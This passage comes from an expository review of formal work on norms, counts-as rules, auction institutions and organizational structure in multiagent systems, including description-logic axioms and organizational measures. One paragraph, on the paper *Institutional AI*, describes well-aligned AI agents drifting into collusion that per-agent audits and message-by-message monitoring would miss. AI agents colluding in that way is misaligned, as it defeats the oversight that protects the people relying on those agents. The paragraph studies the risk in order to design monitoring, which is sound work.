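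SEND33 ⊑ ACCEPT survives in the fragment, but the ban must change because it uses ∀. Grossi and colleagues suggest adding a state type for legal states. One can then write

∃DISCRIMINATE.legal ⊑ ⊥

which means that no discriminating act can end in a legal state. This is weaker than the original, since the fragment has no way to express that every state is either legal or a violation. The translation of "discriminate" is lost altogether, because it contains a test and a negation. A designer could still state directly that accepting a Dutch requester never ends in a legal state, but that formula no longer contains the statute's word. The paper also proposes using such fragments as approximations, with the designer writing in the full logic and a program compiling the result into the smaller one.

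### Violations as labels, and rules about rules

In *Norms as ascriptions of violations*, Grossi (2011) developed the reduction into a theory of norms called the "ascriptive view". The theory combines Anderson's idea with a new definition of counts-as statements and an analysis of how fine-grained a vocabulary is. In King's summary of Grossi's approach, p is a duty in a context if not-p counts as a violation in that context.

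The keywords of *Norms as ascriptions of violations* include Chisholm's paradox, one of several puzzles about duties that apply when someone has breached another duty. King describes a similar puzzle, in which there must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. Once there is a fence, the duty to have a white one implies, in standard deontic logic, a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the duty to have none. The reduction avoids the contradiction because it only labels states as violations. But if there is just one label, any fence is already a violation, whatever its color, so the second norm has an effect only if it has its own violation label.

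King needed norms about norms to check laws against higher laws. One case was the European Union's Data Retention Directive, which required member states to make communications companies store metadata, such as the times of phone calls, for six to 24 months. The European Court of Justice held that this violated the Union's charter of rights. King shares Grossi's view that constitutive rules connect abstract norms to concrete ones, but calls reducing norms to such rules "a major stumbling block". With an explicit operator, one can write that it is prohibited to oblige anyone to store a user's metadata without consent. After the reduction, one counts-as rule must be placed inside another, so that the rule "storing metadata counts as compliance" itself counts as a violation.

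King therefore keeps explicit obligations and prohibitions, and works from the concrete to the abstract. Storing metadata counts as storing personal data, so an obligation to store metadata counts as an obligation to store personal data. But the contents of a call are personal data too, so a law counts as prohibiting the storage of personal data only if it prohibits storing both metadata and contents. In *A Formal Road*, which works from the abstract to the concrete, a ban on an abstract act applies to every concrete act that falls under it.

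King's objection is weaker against that paper than against norms written as plain counts-as rules. There, "obligatory" is a state type and can occur inside other formulas. With one violation label for national law and another for European law, one can write

¬consent ⊓ ∀¬STORE.violation_national ⊑ violation_European

where ⊓ means "and". If the user hasn't consented, and every step other than storing would breach national law, then the state is already a breach of European law. King reports that Boella and van der Torre also nested violations, but in their version nobody breaches the higher norm until somebody breaches the lower one. In the formula above, the national duty is enough. Its weakness is that it can't distinguish a legal duty to store data from a machine that can do nothing else, because ∀¬STORE.violation_national holds trivially when no other step is possible.

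Alvarez-Napagao (2015), in *Bringing social reality to Multiagent and Service architectures*, studies how to monitor systems while they run. The thesis, supervised by Grossi's co-author Vázquez-Salceda, uses Grossi's terms "classificatory" and "proper classificatory" for counts-as rules. It translates norms into production rules, which are if-then instructions that a program carries out whenever its stored facts match the "if" part. It also preserves the deontic side of norms, with a formalism based on deontic logic. The use cases include a pill dispenser and two video games, one of which has a norm that forbids driving through a red light. A monitor can detect that breach from a single event, but to detect a server that favours Dutch users, it would have to store and compare past decisions.

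*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes explicit norms, monitoring, rewards and sanctions for groups of current AI agents. It uses mechanism design, the study of how to set up incentives, rather than the logic of counts-as. One danger it describes is that individually well-aligned agents may drift into collusion that an audit of any single agent would miss. A bridge axiom that classifies messages one at a time would probably miss this collusion too.

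## An auction: from roles and powers to organizational structure

The ban on discrimination applied to every server, but in an auction most norms apply to a program because it is a buyer or a seller. The institution therefore has to settle who holds these roles and what follows from holding them. In *A Formal Road*, Grossi and colleagues treat a role as a set of norms of three kinds. Institutive norms determine how an agent takes up the role, status norms determine what duties, rights and powers it has while in the role, and terminative norms determine how it leaves.

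The table lists the buyer's norms, with simpler names than in the paper. "Buyer" means that a program holds the buyer role, and "seller" means that the program it deals with holds the seller role.

| Kind | Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Institutive | ¬buyer ⊓ qualified ⊑ ∀ENROL.buyer | Enrolling makes a qualified program a buyer |
| Institutive | SENDCARD ∘ CONFIRM ⊑ ENROL | Sending a card number and then getting a confirmation counts as enrolling |
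| Terminative | buyer ⊑ ∀LEAVE.¬buyer | Leaving ends the role |
| Terminative | SEND9 ⊑ LEAVE | Sending message 9 counts as leaving |
| Status | buyer ⊓ seller ⊓ won ⊑ ∀¬PAY.violation | After a winning bid, any step other than paying ends in a violation by the buyer |
| Status | buyer ⊓ seller ⊑ ∀BID.placed | When a buyer bids, the bid is in place |
| Status | SEND49 ⊑ BID | Sending message 49 to the seller counts as bidding |

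One formula expresses both the buyer's duty to pay and the seller's right to payment. The power to bid requires two axioms, one for the institutional effect of bidding and a bridge axiom for the message that counts as a bid.

A designer would have to add to this sketch of an auction. Message 49 carries no amount, so each price needs its own message. The axioms also don't reserve bidding for buyers. If a program that never enrolled sends message 49, that counts as bidding, but the axioms don't determine whether a bid is then in place. The winner must pay in the very next step, and a winner that sends message 9 instead commits a violation. But a program that has left no longer owes anything, because the duty to pay comes with the role.

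### Entitled to bid and able to bid

These norms entitle a buyer to bid, but they don't ensure that it can send message 49. Grossi and colleagues compare this to a priest who has the power to marry couples but can't marry anyone if he can't perform the necessary speech acts. A permission is likewise useless to an agent that has no way to act on it.

What agents can do depends on the system's infrastructure. The paper models the infrastructure as a second TBox, which states, for every brute action in the bridge axioms, exactly when that action is possible and exactly when its negation is. For example,

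⊤ ⊑ ∃SEND49.⊤

means that from every state some step of sending message 49 is possible. Since sending it counts as bidding, bidding is always possible too. With "online" in place of the left-hand ⊤, the axiom would guarantee this only while the buyer is online. The same institution can have many infrastructures, and Grossi and colleagues call an institution together with one of them a "concrete institution".

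A designer can also use the infrastructure to regiment a norm. Suppose that paying means paying by bank transfer or by card, and let "due" stand for "buyer ⊓ seller ⊓ won". The designer then adds

due ≡ ∃(BANK ⊔ CARD).⊤

¬due ≡ ∃¬(BANK ⊔ CARD).⊤

Payment is now possible exactly when it is due, and a step without payment is possible exactly when none is due. The duty to pay remains in the institution, but the winner can't breach it. This remedy is drastic because the states describe the whole system, so until the winner pays, no other program can take a step that doesn't include the payment.

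The paper defines "not paying" as any pair of states that isn't a payment, even if the system can't move from one to the other. Taken literally, the formulas can exclude all such pairs only if a payment can lead from the winner's state to every state, including those where the seller has received nothing. The formulas work as Grossi and colleagues describe if "not paying" covers only the steps the system can take. The duty to pay needs the same restriction, because otherwise even the state before the auction opened would have to be a violation.

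### From norms to links, and back

A buyer and a seller are also positions in an organization. In *A Formal Road*, the organizational graph of roles has two kinds of link, "can" and "ought". Each link has a label with an action and a condition. The translation looks for statements of two forms in the concrete institution:

- r ⊓ s ⊓ C ⊑ ∃α.⊤ becomes a "can" link: holders of role r can do α towards holders of role s when C holds.
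- r ⊓ s ⊓ C ⊑ ∀¬α.violation becomes an "ought" link: they ought to do α when C holds.

In the auction, the duty to pay becomes an "ought" link from buyer to seller, on the condition that the buyer has won. If message 49 is always possible, there is also an unconditional "can" link for sending it. A designer can add links for statements that follow from the axioms, such as another "can" link for bidding. In its own example of such an inference, the paper mistakenly concludes that buyers can always pay sellers when the duty is regimented. That infrastructure makes payment possible only after a winning bid, so the link's label needs to include this condition.

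The translation also works in the other direction. If a designer wants the holders of four roles all to be able to message each other, the graph has twelve "can" links, each of which is a requirement on the infrastructure. An "ought" link amounts to a norm, and the designer can check whether the institution already implies that norm or whether it makes the rules stricter.

But the graph doesn't fully determine the institution, because it omits the bridge axioms. Suppose one auction treats message 49 as a bid and message 50 as a withdrawal, and another does the reverse. In both, a buyer can always send either message, and so can always bid or withdraw. The two auctions therefore have the same "can" links, but a program written for one would withdraw in the other when it should bid. Grossi and colleagues conclude that the specific value of an institution lies in how it connects institutional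 terms with brute ones.

Besides the bridge axioms, the graph leaves out the power to bid, because the axiom that a buyer's bidding puts a bid in place has neither of the two forms. It also has no links for the norms on enrolling and leaving, so it shows what buyers can and must do towards sellers but not how a program becomes a buyer.

### Power, coordination and control

Two years earlier, in *Foundations of Organizational Structures in Multiagent Systems*, Grossi and colleagues had classified links by their function. Designers often drew an organization as a single tree of authority, which left unclear whether someone with authority over a manager also had authority over the manager's staff. The paper instead separates power, which concerns the delegation of tasks, from coordination, which concerns the flow of information, and control, which concerns supervision. Each link makes a certain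 action effective:

| Link from role r to role s | What the holder of r does | What the link guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Delegates a goal to the holder of s | The holder of s has a duty to achieve it |
| Coordination | Informs the holder of s of something | The holder of s knows it |
| Control | Monitors a task of the holder of s | If the result is missing, the holder of r has a duty to achieve it |

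In symbols, if there is a power link from r to s, agent a holds r and agent b holds s, then

[delegate(a, b, φ)] O_b φ

where [α] means "after α" and O_b φ means that b ought to bring about φ. Agents can delegate without a power link, but then no duty need result. A control link also obliges its holder to monitor whenever it knows that the other agent has a duty. Coordination creates no duty in this version, though the paper mentions that one could read it as a duty to inform.

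An example auction house has a manager, an auctioneer, a cashier and a clerk, and the manager has all three kinds of link to the cashier. The manager delegates to the cashier the task of sending an invoice. The cashier now has a duty to send it but may not know this, so the manager must also inform the cashier. Finally, the manager checks whether the cashier sent the invoice and, if not, has to send it. Grossi and colleagues regard this sequence of delegating, informing and monitoring as the basic unit of organizational performance.

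"Designing Invisible Handcuffs" calls an organization sound if every power link from a role r to a role s meets two conditions. There must be a path of coordination links from r to s, so that news of the duty can reach s, and some role must control s. A sound organization can still fail, because the controller may neglect its own duty. Adding another role to control the controller only moves the problem up a level.

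Power links can also conflict. The paper warns that a role with several superiors may receive incompatible orders, but in its logic an agent's duties never contradict each other. If the manager orders the cashier to send the invoice and the auctioneer then orders the cashier not to, only the auctioneer's later order is in force, whereas a real cashier could be subject to both.

These three dimensions correspond only partly to the links in *A Formal Road*. The duty to monitor can be an "ought" link, but a power link concerns the effect of an act of delegation and, like the power to bid, has no counterpart among the "can" and "ought" links. A handbook chapter, *Structural aspects of agent organizations* (2009), brings the two approaches closer by defining the meaning of the organizational graph in description logic, the language of the institutional model.

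### Who answers for a failure?

*Organizational Structure and Responsibility* (Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum, 2006) examines which member is responsible when a group fails in a duty. It starts from a plan that divides the group's task and assigns each part to a role. Whoever holds the role has task-based responsibility for that part. An agent is causally responsible if what it does, or fails to do, makes the task impossible or harder to achieve, and blameworthy if it also knew that this would happen.

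Their example is an editorial board. The chair forgets to tell a member to review some papers within a week, the member doesn't review them, and the board can't notify the authors in time. The member caused the delay but is not to blame for it. The coordination link determines who is at fault. In this version of the theory, someone who has such a link and has checked a fact must pass it on, and the chair is responsible for informing a member who can't do the task otherwise.

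The difference between the kinds of responsibility matters when a task is delegated. Suppose the auction house's plan assigns invoicing to the manager, who delegates it to the cashier. The cashier now has a duty to send the invoice, and causes the failure if none goes out. But the manager keeps the task-based responsibility, because the plan still assigns the task to the manager's role. Royakkers and colleagues call an agent in the manager's position "socially responsible" for the failure, meaning that the agent is accountable to the organization.

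Their test for causal responsibility is too broad, though. An agent passes it if the failure hasn't happened yet and always follows the agent's act. If the deadline will pass whatever anyone does, every agent that acts counts as a cause. The test should also require that the failure would not have happened without the act.

### Comparing a hierarchy with a team

*Structural Aspects of the Evaluation of Agent Organizations*, a 2006 workshop paper by Grossi, Dignum and colleagues, defines measures for the kind of numerical comparison that Grossi proposes in the thesis. The auction house's four roles are enough to show how the measures work. In the hierarchy, the only links are from the manager to the other three roles. In the team, every role has a link to every other. To keep the example simple, power, coordination and control follow the same pattern within each structure. With four roles,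 there are twelve possible links of each kind.

| Measure | What it calculates | Hierarchy | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Links ÷ possible links | 3/12 = 0.25 | 12/12 = 1 |
| Connectedness | Share of pairs of roles with a chain of links between them, in whatever direction | 1 | 1 |
| Economy | 1 − (links − 3)/(12 − 3), where 3 is the fewest links that can connect four roles | 1 | 0 |
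| Unilaterality | Share of links with no link back | 1 | 0 |
| Univocity | Share of roles with at most one incoming link | 1 | 0 |
| Flatness | Share of roles that don't both receive and send links | 1 | 0 |

Further measures compare one kind of link with another. "Overlap" of coordination with power is the share of power links that have a matching coordination link. It is 1 in both structures. "Chain" of control with power is the share of order-giving roles that somebody controls. It is 0 in the hierarchy, where nobody controls the manager, and 1 in the team. "In-cover" of control with power is the share of order-receiving roles that somebody controls. In the paper's eight-role example, five roles receive orders and four of those have a controller, so the value is 4/5. If the fifth role fails at a task, nobody has to step in.

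Grossi and colleagues use these numbers to assess three qualities. Robustness means staying stable when parts fail, and it requires redundancy, such as several roles that can give the same order, two-way information links that can replace a broken chain of command, and controllers who are themselves under control. Flexibility means coping with changing tasks. A large power structure hinders it by sending tasks along fixed routes, while good coordination makes it easier to find an agent who can do something new. Efficiency means getting the work done with few resources, and since each link uses some, a tree is best.

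For each quality, the paper lists the measures that matter and whether the ideal value is 0 or 1. The two auction houses reach the following numbers of ideal values:

| Quality | Ideal values listed | Reached by the hierarchy | Reached by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Flexibility | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Efficiency | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The paper doesn't sum or weight the measures, so these counts are only a rough guide, but they do show the conflict it describes. Efficiency requires an economy of 1 for coordination links, while robustness and flexibility require 0, so no structure can be best at all three. One compromise is a structure in which no measure can improve without another getting worse. If the designer knows what environment to expect, it may be better to favour one quality.

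Some of the measures are less informative than they look. Connectedness is 1 in both auction houses, but if the manager drops out, the remaining roles stay connected only in the team. The formulas for power also count only the roles that have power links. If the manager loses power over the auctioneer and the clerk, one link remains between two roles, and completeness rises from 1/4 to 1/2. By the paper's criteria, reducing the manager's power has made the organization less flexible. Completeness is undefined when there are no links, so the teams without any power structure, which the paper presents as the model of flexibility, have no score for power. Counting every role in the organization would stop completeness from rising when the manager loses power, and setting it to 0 when there are no links would give those teams a score.

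Grossi and colleagues use arguments from organization theory to connect the measures to the three qualities. Their workshop paper reports no experiment, and they don't claim that structure alone explains how an organization performs. *Evaluating organizational configurations* (Penserini, Dignum and colleagues, 2009) used a crisis management scenario to validate a graph-based method for comparing designs. One scenario is weak evidence for a general claim, such as that redundant power links make organizations more robust. A more direct test would organize the same agents first as a hierarchy and then as a team, disable one agent at random in each, and count how many tasks each group still completes.

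Such a test would have to vary the workload, which the measures leave out. Corkill, Garant and Lesser (2015) examined two existing implementations of organized software agents to explore the intuition that organization matters most when the workload approaches the limit of what the agents can do. Mostly idle agents get the work done under almost any organization, and severely overloaded agents fail under all of them. If that is right, a hierarchy and a team could score very differently on every measure but perform equally well when the workload is light.
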